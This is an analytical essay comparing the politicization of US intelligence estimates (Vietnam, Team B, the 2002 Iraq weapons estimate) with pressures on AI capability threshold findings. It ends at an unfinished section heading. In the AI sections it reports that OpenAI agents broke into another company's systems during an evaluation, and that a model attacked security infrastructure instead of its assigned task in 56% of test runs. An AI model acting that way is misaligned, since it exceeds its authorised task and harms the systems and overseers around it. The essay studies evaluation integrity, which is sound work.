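# What the politicization of intelligence estimates teaches about protecting AI capability findings

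## Threshold findings, intelligence estimates and the meaning of politicization

A threshold finding is a formal judgment that an AI model has, has not, or may have reached a capability level set in advance as requiring action, such as a pause or stronger safeguards. AI companies already write such findings about their own models. Government evaluators may have to write them too, and in the United States the job would most likely fall to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Findings about a domestic company are awkward because the officials who receive them may be counting on that company to win a technological race, or may be in a public quarrel with it. In either case, they may want a particular answer before the evaluator has finished testing.

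American intelligence analysts have worked under this kind of pressure since the early Cold War. They judge foreign threats for officials whose policies those judgments may undercut. The best-known case is the October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons, which was wrong. Afterward, the government wrote rules on how analysts must reason and record disagreement, chiefly Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). AI evaluators have no comparably long record.

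### Capability thresholds

The large AI developers publish safety frameworks that list in advance the capabilities that would be intolerably risky without safeguards. They then test each new model for those capabilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes three common methods. Testers can compare a new model with an older one the company already considers safe. They can check whether the model can do the step that experts think stops most attackers. Or they can have novices work through a simulated attack, some with the model's help and some without, and measure the difference.

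OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, with tools but without human intervention, it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

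That text dates from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise it, but the company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still sorted tests by the same two levels. Both GPT-6.2 models received a Critical rating for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

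Other thresholds leave more to judgment. One in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns the automation of AI research. A model can reach it if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the research threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). When the evidence leaves that much room for judgment, a writer who knows which answer is wanted can reach it without stating anything false.

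### National Intelligence Estimates

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most formal joint written judgment on a question, often one about the future or about something a foreign government is hiding. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, produces it. A council officer leads the drafting, analysts from across the agencies review the text together, and the agency heads approve it. An agency that still disagrees can record its dissent in the final document. The estimate opens with its key judgments, the summary conclusions that are often the only part policymakers read. Most estimates are secret, but some leak and presidents declassify others, so people can use them to promote or block a policy. Warner (2019), in *Politicization and Advantage*, cites the China scholar Kenneth Lieberthal's complaint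 that political operators search estimates for ammunition. They would surely use a finding that a famous company's model is dangerous in the same way.

### Evidence, judgment and decision

Intelligence estimates and threshold findings are both judgments about what evidence means. Some people gather the evidence, others make the judgment, and an official or executive then decides what to do. OpenAI went through all three steps in the late summer of 2026 with a model called Astra.

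On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. On the strength of this "may have reached" finding, OpenAI immediately paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It published fuller evidence on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by human experts, it also produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded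 that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Those last two steps are consistent, because the framework permits the release of a Critical model once the company is satisfied that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and OpenAI had decided that they did. Since the rating is separate from the release decision, someone can accept the test results and agree that they justify a Critical rating but still argue that the release was reckless, or argue that the release was sensible and the rating overcautious.

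At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. The leaders also appoint the group's members and may decide without its participation, although the company's board can reverse their decisions. Intelligence agencies have a similar weakness. The former CIA officer Paul Pillar points out in *The Perils of Politicization* that their chiefs usually report to the policymakers whose preferences are not supposed to influence the analysis. Moving the testing from a company to a government body separates the evaluator from the developer, but not from the officials above the evaluator.

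Those officials may properly reject a judgment they dislike. Pillar holds that policymakers are entitled, even obliged, to make their own analysis. Analysts are sometimes wrong, and policymakers answer for the outcome. Warner quotes President Nixon telling his intelligence officers in June 1969, "I'm the only one who has to run". So an official who reads that a model has crossed a threshold may let the company proceed, perhaps because the safeguards look adequate or because a foreign rival already has the same capability. The official may even say publicly that the evaluators have misread their tests.

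The official may not change the evaluators' document to read "has not reached". Others, including legislators, allied governments and the people who must design the safeguards, rely on that document and would mistake the official's preference for a test result. Nobody could later work out whether the official or the evaluators had been right. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, proposes that Congress require a written rationale for any substantive revision of finished analysis and the preservation of dissents, so that agency directors can overrule their analysts "but not in the dark".

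The line between questioning a finding and politicizing it is hard to maintain in practice. Curlee, a former CIA analyst who has also worked on the White House side, borrows the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal's image of a semipermeable membrane: questions and information pass freely between policymakers and analysts, while conclusions stay on the analysts' side. But a question can also push analysts toward a conclusion. It is fair to ask an evaluator, "Did you test the model with proper tools?" Asking a fourth time, with no new argument and always about the same unwelcome result, puts pressure on the evaluator to change it.

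### Politicization and its forms

Pillar defines politicization as compromising the objectivity of intelligence, or of how people use it, to serve policy or political aims. Including use matters because an official can mislead the public with an estimate that analysts fully endorse. Some writers apply the term only to the intelligence itself. The broader definition is more useful for AI, where people can widely repeat a single test score without its context.

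Making analysis relevant to policymakers is different from politicizing it. The political scientist Richard Betts, whom Warner discusses, thinks it good and useful for analysts to present their work in ways that engage policymakers' concerns, as long as policy preferences never determine the judgment itself.

Curlee sorts politicization into four forms. She served on the second Trump administration's National Security Council staff and now openly criticizes that administration, and she bases her fourth form largely on its conduct. The first three rest on much older cases.

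Direct manipulation means demanding a different conclusion or appointing leaders who will supply the desired one. Curlee recounts that in Baghdad in March 2005, a general took her seat, deleted a graph of rising attacks from her laptop, and told her to print the result for his call with the president an hour later. She admits that she printed it. The AI equivalent is an official ordering an evaluator to change "has reached" to "may have reached".

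Officials can politicize an estimate indirectly, without giving an order. They signal the answer they want through repeated requests, the questions they choose and the people they give access to. In AI, an official might keep asking for retests of one company's model but never of its competitors' models.

Officials can cherry-pick intelligence without changing the analysis. They promote fringe reporting that suits them, or declassify only the parts that help their case and keep the dissents secret. The AI equivalent is publishing the one benchmark on which a model did poorly and withholding what expert testers got it to do.

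Retaliation targets the workforce through dismissals, public denunciation, and the loss of the security clearances that analysts depend on for their livelihoods. An evaluator's staff could lose their jobs or their access to models after an unwelcome finding. Whoever writes the next finding might then soften it without being asked.

Curlee considers direct manipulation the easiest form of politicization to recognise and perhaps the rarest, and indirect manipulation the hardest to prove. Pillar argues that overt pressure accounts for only a small share of politicization, and that analysts find it relatively easy to resist because everyone can see that it is improper. Analysts mostly know what policymakers want to hear without being told, because they see how officials react to earlier reports and can read their speeches. Praise from senior officials also influences them, since it is a mark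 of success in an intelligence agency and tends to go to analysis that supports current policy. The head of an AI testing centre would similarly know, without being told, whether the government wanted a national company cleared. If Pillar is right, a rule that forbids officials to order changes to findings is worth having, but it addresses the smaller part of the problem.

Analysts also have preferences of their own. Pillar thinks they seldom act on them, because objectivity is central to their professional self-respect and slanting the work would be self-destructive. Warner is not persuaded, because pressure from above is also risky and self-defeating, yet it happens all the time. Nobody knows how often analysts slant their work to suit their own preferences. Warner's best American example is from 1965 to 1970, when CIA economic analysts argued that North Vietnam was not moving arms through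 the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. They held to this as contrary signs accumulated, until Cambodian officers produced proof. A CIA historian later interviewed the participants and found that some had believed the US military wanted to expand the war into Cambodia and were determined not to provide an excuse. The historian concluded that policy preferences had reinforced existing analytic biases.

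Something similar could easily happen in AI testing. People who join an evaluator because they fear the technology may read an ambiguous result as crossing the threshold, while those who hope for a job at the company under test may read it as falling short of it.

### Pressure in both directions

Politicized intelligence can play threats down as well as exaggerate them, although the Iraq case has left an impression of exaggeration. Pillar gives examples of both. During the Vietnam War, the Johnson administration and the military command wanted to show progress, so they pressed for lower estimates of enemy strength. Before the invasion of Iraq, the George W. Bush administration wanted support for a war, so it combined scraps of reporting into an "alliance" between Iraq and al-Qaida. Curlee takes from the political scientist Joshua Rovner an explanation that fits both cases: leaders oversell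 a policy, stake their credibility on the claim, and then need the analysis to match, so whether a threat is exaggerated or played down depends on the policy.

A government that has oversold a domestic AI company as its champion against foreign rivals will want to hear that the company's newest model has not crossed a threshold, because a finding that it has could stop development or delay a release. Officials who have fallen out with a company could use the same finding to justify a pause or restriction that hurts the company under cover of a technical judgment. Pressure to find that a model has crossed a threshold may also be harder to notice than pressure to find that it has not, since a strict evaluator looks conscientious.

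The two pressures would affect different parts of the work. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools and repeated attempts. An official who wants a model cleared benefits from weak elicitation, because a model that nobody has pushed hard will look safe. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and Anthropic has admitted that some of its evaluations in 2024 lacked basic techniques. Cutting the testing short could therefore understate what a model can do without putting a false statement in the report.

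An official who wants a model condemned could mislead people by leaving out the context of a test result. Testers often remove a model's safeguards to see how it behaves without them. In one such test, which OpenAI built after its agents had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs instead of doing its assigned task. OpenAI cautioned that the figure does not describe normal use, but an official could omit the test conditions and still quote the number accurately.

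A "may have reached" finding is often the honest answer, as it was for Astra in early August, but one official will want to announce that the threshold has not been reached and another that it has. An accusation of politicization doesn't by itself show that a finding was distorted. Warner describes lawmakers and policymakers who make that accusation to gain ground in a policy dispute, and a company's friends or enemies could do the same to an evaluator that had done its job properly. To tell whether the accusation is true, someone outside the dispute has to be able to compare the finding with the evidence behind it.

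## Analysts and policymakers before Iraq, 1949 to 1991

The argument over how close analysts should get to policymakers is almost as old as the CIA, which Congress created in 1947. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, thought analysts who work for policymakers end up telling them what they want to hear. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analytical side for much of the 1980s, thought policymakers don't end up reading the work of analysts who keep their distance.

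### Kent and Gates

Kent spent the Second World War as a research chief in the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's forerunner. In 1945 the government moved his unit to the State Department, which scattered the researchers among its regional policy bureaus, directly under the assistant secretaries. Kent resigned the next year and wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). In *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, the CIA veteran Jack Davis says he thinks no book on American intelligence analysis has had more influence.

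In Kent's view, analysts supply expert knowledge of the outside world, and officials who understand American politics use it to make policy. An analyst who works directly for one of those officials soon learns which conclusion the official would like, and Kent thought this made already hard questions harder. He believed good administration could fix most other problems of working under policy officials, such as trivial assignments and slack research standards. But he saw no way to prevent analysis from being shaped by the boss's wishes and fears, so he wanted analysts in a separate organisation.

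In 1949 Kent wanted intelligence and policy organisations kept apart, but he wanted analysts to pursue policymakers for guidance by every means available. He conceded that being too far from policy was a greater danger than being too close, although people remember him as the advocate of distance. He grew warier of closeness after years as head of the CIA office that drafted National Intelligence Estimates. According to Davis, he warned that analysts who "go downtown" would begin to "serve power rather than truth".

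In 1963, Kent's office also came under pressure from inside the CIA. According to Pillar, the agency's director, John McCone, sent back a pessimistic draft estimate on Vietnam and told the analysts to heed officials who were more hopeful. McCone's standing at the White House had suffered after analysts wrongly judged that the Soviets would not put missiles in Cuba. The analysts revised the draft, but within months events had confirmed the original, and McCone apologised.

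Gates feared a different failure, that officials would ignore intelligence. He had served on the National Security Council staff in the 1970s and seen how little officials used the CIA's papers. He argued that intelligence is worthless if nobody uses it, that officials use only what bears on the choices they face, and that analysts cannot write such papers without knowing what officials are trying to do. Analysts therefore had to be "down in the trenches with the policymakers". The diplomat Robert Blackwill's experience supports this argument. According to an article published by the CIA, he told a class of some 30 agency managers in 1987 that he never read their analytic papers, because the analysts did not know what he was trying to get done and so could not help him do it.

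Blackwill's remark supports the claim that policymakers don't read distant analysis, but it doesn't show that analysts who work closely with them stay honest. Gates argued for that separately. In *The CIA and American Foreign Policy* (1987), he admitted that policymakers often try to influence analysis through carefully phrased questions, withheld information and occasionally intimidation. He trusted analysts to resist, partly because they enjoy proving officials wrong, sometimes too much. He also trusted Congress, which received some 5,000 CIA reports in 1986. With members of both parties reading them, he thought slanting would be foolish as well as unethical. Congressional scrutiny is a reasonable safeguard against slanted reports, but it doesn't protect a report that a manager has stopped, because Congress never sees it.

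Kent's and Gates's positions overlap more than their reputations suggest. Davis points out that Gates was partly reviving Kent's own call for guidance, although the experienced analysts in Davis's mid-1980s classes kept invoking Kent's name to resist Gates.

### Enemy strength in Vietnam, 1967

In 1967 the CIA gave way in a dispute over the number of enemy forces in South Vietnam, even though it had all the organisational independence Kent had asked for. Harold Ford, a former senior analyst, describes the dispute in a history he wrote for the CIA. Analysts and the US military command in Saigon roughly agreed on the number of regular troops but disagreed about the irregulars, who were part-time guerrillas and village militia. The command put the irregulars at 112,760, a figure it had not changed for more than a year and a half.

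Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, concluded from captured documents in September 1966 that the figure for irregulars should at least double. By December he put total enemy strength at 600,000. In a memorandum later released by the CIA, he noted that an unpublished study by the command had counted 198,000 irregulars. Many colleagues shared his general view, although he later cast himself as a lone voice. In May 1967, when the command's total was 292,000, the CIA told the State Department that the real total was probably around 500,000 and might be higher. But few accepted Adams's highest numbers. According to another CIA memorandum, his peers and superiors generally thought that a conclusive challenge to the command needed considerably more research.

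Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the command's count, told a CIA colleague in July that he personally shared the 500,000 estimate but had to stay within 300,000. General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, explained why in a cable the following month. Including the militia would bring the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, but the command had been giving the press a figure of about 299,000 and "projecting an image of success". Abrams expected reporters to draw a gloomy conclusion from the higher total, so he wanted the militia left out of the coming estimate altogether.

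Richard Helms, the CIA's director, wanted an agreed number. In September he sent his Vietnam adviser, George Carver, to Saigon with a team that included Adams. Carver cabled that the command was stonewalling, "obviously under orders", and would accept no total above 298,000. The command's intelligence chief called the figures a final offer. Robert Komer ran the pacification programme and was close to President Johnson. George Allen, a CIA analyst who sided with Adams, recalled Komer telling Carver over dinner that the true figure was "beside the point", because a larger one would leak and cause a public disaster.

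After three days Carver gave in. The parties settled on 249,000 troops and guerrillas, listed 85,000 political cadres separately, and gave no number for the militia. Adams and Komer later said that Helms had cabled Carver to concede. Carver denied it, and Helms did not remember sending a cable, though he recalled thinking that it "didn't mean a damn" which figures they agreed on. Ford's CIA history does not settle the question but offers plausible motives for such an order. Helms was already arguing with the military and the White House about whether the bombing of North Vietnam was working, and he needed the military's goodwill on other questions.

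The finished estimate of 13 November was lower still, at 208,000 at most, compared with 285,000 to 305,000 the previous year. The text included a warning that the enemy's total strength was considerably greater than the military figure, but it appeared deep in the document, well after the conclusions and a table of precise-looking numbers. Eight days later General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, told the National Press Club that the enemy's forces were steadily declining. At the end of January 1968 those forces attacked across the country in the Tet Offensive.

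Some CIA officers continued to defend the bargain. R. Jack Smith, then head of analysis, thought the evidence for the higher figure was "spongy", and Carver argued that the enemy's failure to follow up on Tet showed that the agreed numbers had been about right. It was unclear who counted as a soldier, and honest doubt about the militia would have justified a wide range or a recorded dissent, but not a ceiling that the command had set before anyone discussed the evidence. Colonel Daniel Graham, the command's chief estimator, had defended that ceiling hardest in Saigon. Years later he admitted to Allen that he had never believed the figure and had defended it because it was the command's position.

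Adams made his charges public in *Harper's* in 1975. The fullest record came out only when Westmoreland sued the broadcaster CBS over the affair. The historian Edwin Moïse notes that the trial released a huge amount of information in 1984 and 1985. Outsiders had to wait seventeen years to compare the estimate with the evidence behind it.

### Team B, 1976

The loudest complaint about the CIA in the 1970s was that it understated Soviet strength. The complaint had some basis, since the agency had underestimated Soviet missile deployments in the late 1960s. Warner records President Nixon complaining in June 1969 that its projections had been too low for four years. In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent private citizens, proposed giving outside experts the same secret evidence as the government's analysts and letting them write a competing estimate.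 William Colby, then the CIA's director, rejected the proposal, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted it.

The outsiders, known as Team B, worked in three panels, on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The trouble came from the third panel, chaired by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia and a critic of détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow. Its advisers included Paul Nitze, a veteran advocate of a larger nuclear force. Its members included Daniel Graham, by now a retired general, who had argued for a low estimate of enemy strength in 1967 but helped to argue in 1976 that the Soviet threat was large. The panel acknowledged in its report that its members had been picked from experts known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat than the one in the official estimates.

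Pipes's panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking strategic superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. It said the official analysts had missed this because they counted weapons and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about deterrence as Americans did. The criticism of their method had some merit, since a count of missiles doesn't show what a government intends to do with them. But the panel made a worse mistake by treating missing evidence as a sign of a threat, which meant that no observation could count against the threat. When it found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new, non-acoustic way of detecting submarines, it suggested that the system might already be in service undetected.

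The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The political scientist Anne Hessing Cahn, who studied the episode after the Cold War, put the actual number at 235. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and CIA analyst, reviewed the declassified report and found that nearly all the panel's specific corrections to the official estimates were wrong, and that the errors always overstated the threat. The missile-accuracy panel had also argued that Soviet weapons were more precise than the official analysts thought, but a Reagan-era estimate later found them less accurate than previously believed. *The Evil Abstraction*, in The Nation, quotes testimony by the CIA's Lawrence Gershwin that this finding "caused a lot of grief".

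Outside review can still be useful, because analysts who have worked together for years share assumptions that strangers with the same evidence may notice. But a second opinion is informative only if it could have come out either way. The government picked Pipes's panel because its members already disagreed with the estimate, so readers learned very little from their continued disagreement. The Senate Intelligence Committee made a similar criticism in 1978, finding that the panel represented only one segment of opinion. Pipes did find a real flaw in the analysts' reasoning, as a partisan reviewer can. But he judged the threat itself as an advocate, and his verdict soon leaked to the press as the finding of independent experts.

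A second team therefore helps only if its members are chosen neutrally, and the same would apply to a panel checking an AI finding. The advisory board that proposed the exercise already thought the official estimates were too soft. A fairer version would have let someone with no stake in the answer choose the members, or put hawks and doves on the same panel and made them write down where they disagreed. It would also have had someone check the outsiders' work as closely as the outsiders checked the CIA's.

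### The Gates hearings, 1991

Bush, by then president, nominated Gates to run the CIA in 1991. Former analysts accused Gates before the Senate Intelligence Committee of slanting the agency's work on the Soviet Union during the 1980s. According to The Nation, two of them credibly claimed that he had blocked reports that challenged the administration's hard line and promoted poor ones that supported it, including a paper arguing that Moscow was behind the 1981 shooting of Pope John Paul II.

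Jennifer Glaudemans, one of the witnesses, later told Democracy Now! (2006) that the committee's staff had begun looking into politicization before the nomination and had already spoken to many of the agency's analysts and managers. If so, the complaint was not simply invented for the confirmation fight. Harold Ford, who wrote the Vietnam history, also opposed Gates, and did so on principle even though the two men got on well, according to The National Interest's *Harold P. Ford and the Integrity of Intelligence*.

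There was also evidence against the charge of slanting. Douglas MacEachin, who had headed the CIA's Soviet office, testified that its analysts had found Soviet military spending levelling off while the defence secretary was issuing dire warnings. They had also judged the Soviets unlikely to start using chemical weapons in a war with NATO, while President Reagan was asking Congress to pay for new American ones. Senator William Cohen defended Gates in an article reprinted in the Congressional Record. He wrote that the hearings had disproved two allegations by one witness, and that critics had brought the committee only a handful of the roughly 2,500 estimates produced in Gates's time as evidence of slanting.

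Cohen's count is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the charge was that Gates had blocked reports, and the 2,500 do not include blocked reports. A few slanted papers on the most contested subjects could also matter more than hundreds of sound ones on grain harvests. Still, MacEachin's examples are hard to reconcile with the idea that Gates had imposed a single line on all Soviet analysis. Pressure on particular papers, with mixed success, is more likely. The committee approved the nomination by 11 votes to 4, and the full Senate by 64 to 31. The following March, in *Guarding Against Politicization*, Gates (1992) told the CIA's staff that even the perception of tainted analysis deeply troubled the agency.

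Richard Betts, whom Warner quotes, calls politicization "a fighting word" that people usually use to accuse someone of bad faith. He cautions that each side in a dispute tends to see the other's disagreement as politicization. Gates made a similar point in 1987, when he said that in 21 years he had never heard anyone call an assessment "cooked" when they agreed with it.

The early Reagan-era estimate on Soviet support for terrorism shows how this happens. Secretary of State Alexander Haig had said publicly that the Soviets were behind international terrorism. According to Gates, analysts set out to prove Haig wrong, and their first drafts left out well-documented indirect Soviet help to terrorist groups. Pillar lists the same issue among the cases in which an administration's policy led to disputes with analysts and revised assessments. Harold Ford testified that the finished 1981 estimate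 found no proof that Moscow was masterminding terrorism, and that this annoyed the CIA's director, William Casey. All three accounts can be true. A manager may write the same comment on a draft whether he sends it back because it omits evidence or because the White House will hate it.

Some accusations are well supported despite Betts's caution. In the Vietnam case, the political motive was explicit in cables written at the time, and officers on the accused side later confirmed it. The 1991 case rests much more on what participants remembered about each other's intentions, so any conclusion about it warrants less confidence. Matthew Tompkins (2025), in *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence*, adds that suspicion can reinforce itself, much as expected inflation does, because readers who expect bias find it in any conclusion they dislike.

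### When leaders apply pressure

Leaders usually don't need to distort intelligence because they can ignore it, which Gates thought was their normal response to analysis they disliked. Joshua Rovner, whose explanation Curlee borrows, argues in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that ignoring it stops being enough when leaders have publicly committed themselves to a policy and face domestic opponents powerful enough to defeat the policy or remove them from office. Those opponents could use a dissenting estimate to show that the government's own experts don't believe its case. Intelligence also persuades people because it seems objective and rests on secrets they cannot check. A leader in this position therefore needs the analysts to agree, or at least to stop disagreeing in writing.

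Rovner contrasts two episodes from Johnson's presidency. In 1964 CIA estimators doubted the domino theory, the idea that if South Vietnam fell, its neighbours would follow one after another. Johnson had not yet staked much in public on the war, and he disregarded them. By 1967 he had half a million troops in Vietnam and faced a sceptical press and growing opposition, and his officials fought over every figure. Both of Rovner's conditions now held, and officials in Saigon explained their reasoning in cables in almost the same terms he uses.

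Team B fits less well. President Gerald Ford had committed himself to détente and arms control, so the first condition suggests he would protect a reassuring estimate, but his administration let hawks attack it. The second condition explains this better. Ford was facing Ronald Reagan in the Republican primaries, and the party's right wing hated détente. In March 1976 Ford stopped using the word. Pressure can evidently come from the people a leader is trying to appease, and it may then push analysis away from the leader's own policy.

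Both conditions held again in the 1980s. The Reagan administration had justified a military build-up with public claims about Soviet power, and parts of Congress and a large peace movement opposed the build-up. Rovner's theory predicts pressure on analysts in this situation, and there is fair evidence of some. But the theory does not predict that analysts will give in, and the findings on Soviet spending and chemical weapons suggest that they often didn't. Much of the alleged pressure came from the CIA's own managers. That fits Pillar's account of people who already know what their superiors want at least as well as it fits Rovner's theory.

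This is an easy test for Rovner's theory, because he developed it partly from the Vietnam and Team B episodes, and three cases would prove little anyway. The theory is useful in practice because outsiders can check both conditions in advance. Newspapers have usually reported whether a leader has made public promises, and whether strong opponents are waiting for those promises to fail, before the analysts begin to write.

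## The October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons and the inquiries that followed

Both conditions that Rovner names held in Washington by late August 2002. Vice President Dick Cheney told a veterans' convention on 26 August that there was "no doubt" Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, meaning chemical, biological or nuclear arms. The Bush administration also needed Congress to authorise a war that many Democrats and several prominent Republicans questioned. The intelligence agencies finished their first National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons on 1 October, and both houses of Congress had voted for war by 11 October. American search teams found no stockpiles after the invasion. In 2004 they concluded that in 1991 Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed nearly all its hidden chemical weapons.

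### Three weeks in September

Four Democratic senators, not the White House, requested the estimate in letters written between 9 and 17 September. The first of them, Richard Durbin, also wanted an unclassified summary for the public. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) gives the fullest account of what happened next. George Tenet, who ran the CIA and oversaw the other agencies, had ordered the work by the morning of 12 September. The agency heads approved and printed the text on 1 October. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council told the committee that an estimate usually takes three to six months and that 60 days would be very fast.

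Four of the council's officers assembled the draft, mostly from papers the agencies had already written. Analysts received it on 23 September, met for one day on the 25th and got a second draft on the 26th. The council skipped the usual reviews by colleagues and outside experts. The vice chairman thought outsiders would have added only "an amen chorus", because nobody held a different view.

The haste did some damage. An Energy Department analyst said that "lots of good scientific debate did not occur". A State Department analyst who doubted that Iraq's drones were meant for germ warfare blamed the schedule for his failure to join the Air Force's dissent on the point. The State Department's dissent on African uranium ended up by accident in the section on aluminium tubes. But most of the analysts said more time would not have changed their main judgments, and the committee agreed. Many of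 the errors were already in the papers the drafters were copying from.

### The key judgments

The White House declassified most of the key judgments in July 2003, and the Australian Parliament's *Appendix F* reprints them. The agencies wrote in the opening paragraph that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. Most agencies believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought Iraq had probably stockpiled between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents, although they admitted having "little specific information" about the stockpile.

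A short list at the end gave the agencies' confidence in selected judgments. They had high confidence that Iraq possessed banned chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence that it had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to have one between 2007 and 2009. They had low confidence in their judgments on what a government deciding on a preventive war would most want to know: when Saddam would use such weapons, whether he would secretly attack the United States at home, and whether he would share the weapons with al-Qaida.

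The agencies also had high confidence that "we are not detecting portions of these weapons programs". Iraq had hidden a great deal before 1991, so the suspicion was reasonable, but it allowed analysts to count missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment. Team B had reasoned in the same way about Soviet submarine detection. The Senate Intelligence Committee noticed that the estimate's admissions of uncertainty sometimes made Iraq's programmes seem larger still.

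These judgments went well beyond the earlier ones. In December 2000 the agencies had written that Iraq did not appear to have restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and until 2002 they had written only that it could have biological weapons. Most of what analysts knew in September 2002 dated from before the 1991 Gulf War. They knew that Iraq had lied to inspectors, was buying equipment with both civilian and military uses, and had rebuilt some old weapons sites, and they inferred the rest. The committee thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq had kept some weapons, but it found that most of the major key judgments either overstated the underlying reports or were not supported by them. The judgments on missiles were the main exception.

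Two CIA analysts later said the flat statement that Iraq "has" the weapons should have begun with "we assess" or "we judge". The longer text contained more of these qualifications, but few people in Congress read it. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary.

### The aluminium tubes

Early in 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminium alloy. Each was 900 mm long and 81 mm in diameter, with walls 3.3 mm thick. Such tubes can be used as rotors in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the form of uranium used in bombs. They can also be used as the bodies of small rockets. UN sanctions barred Iraq from buying them for either purpose.

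On 10 April 2001 the CIA reported that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The Energy Department, whose laboratories employ the government's centrifuge experts, disagreed the next day. Its analysts noted that the tubes were half the diameter of the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, and that Iraq did not seem to be buying the other parts it would need. Iraqi agents were also haggling over prices with many suppliers, which looked more like an ordinary military purchase than a secret nuclear one. By 9 May the department had found a better explanation, that the tubes were for 81 mm rockets. Iraq had long made these rockets from similar tubes, and international inspectors had found more than 66,000 such tubes at an Iraqi factory in 1996.

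The CIA did not change its view. It produced at least nine more reports on the tubes by July 2002, but most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts elsewhere could not read them. Its main technical argument was that the tubes matched a 1950s centrifuge designed by the engineer Gernot Zippe. The CIA put the walls of Zippe's rotors at up to 2.8 mm thick. Energy Department analysts said the walls were no more than 1 mm thick, and Zippe confirmed this when they contacted him. A chart in the estimate still used the wrong figure.

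The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the experts on conventional ground weapons, also supported the CIA and thought the tubes "highly unlikely" to be rocket casings. The centre's analyst later told the committee that he had not known the specifications of the Italian Medusa rocket, which Iraq was copying and which used tubes of the same alloy and dimensions. He had not read the Energy Department's papers or spoken to its analysts. The CIA then asked outside contractors for an opinion, giving them a stack of documents on 16 September 2002. They endorsed the centrifuge theory the next day without consulting the Energy Department about the data.

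Tenet testified that he first heard of the dispute over the tubes in mid-September 2002, almost a year and a half after it began. The estimate's drafters recorded it at length. The Energy Department dissented on the tubes but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, based on other evidence such as attempts to buy magnets. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on both points. It called the available evidence "inadequate to support such a judgment", but did not claim that Iraq had no programme.

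The estimate presented the centrifuge theory as the view of "most agencies", so a reader could easily have mistaken these dissents for a fringe view. That count included the agencies that intercept communications and analyse satellite pictures, which do not weigh all the evidence on a question. The four agencies that did were evenly divided on the tubes. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that the whole nuclear judgment had rested chiefly on the tubes.

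The CIA was no more open-minded in its later tests. In January 2003 it reported that a tube had spun at centrifuge speed for two hours. In May, partly in response to questions from the Energy Department, it corrected the time to 65 minutes and disclosed that only one of 31 tests had reached that speed without visible damage. The CIA's centrifuge analyst explained why the agency had not involved the department: "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". Meanwhile, international inspectors had traced the records in Iraq and found that an engineer had tightened the tubes' specifications because his ministry wanted a better rocket without a new design.

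The CIA took its position on the tubes in April 2001, more than a year before the public campaign for war, so the campaign cannot have caused the original mistake, but it made the mistake harder to correct. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a private research group that followed the dispute, reported that officials first presented the tubes to the public as if no one disagreed. Several government analysts told the group that they were under pressure to say nothing publicly.

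### Curveball

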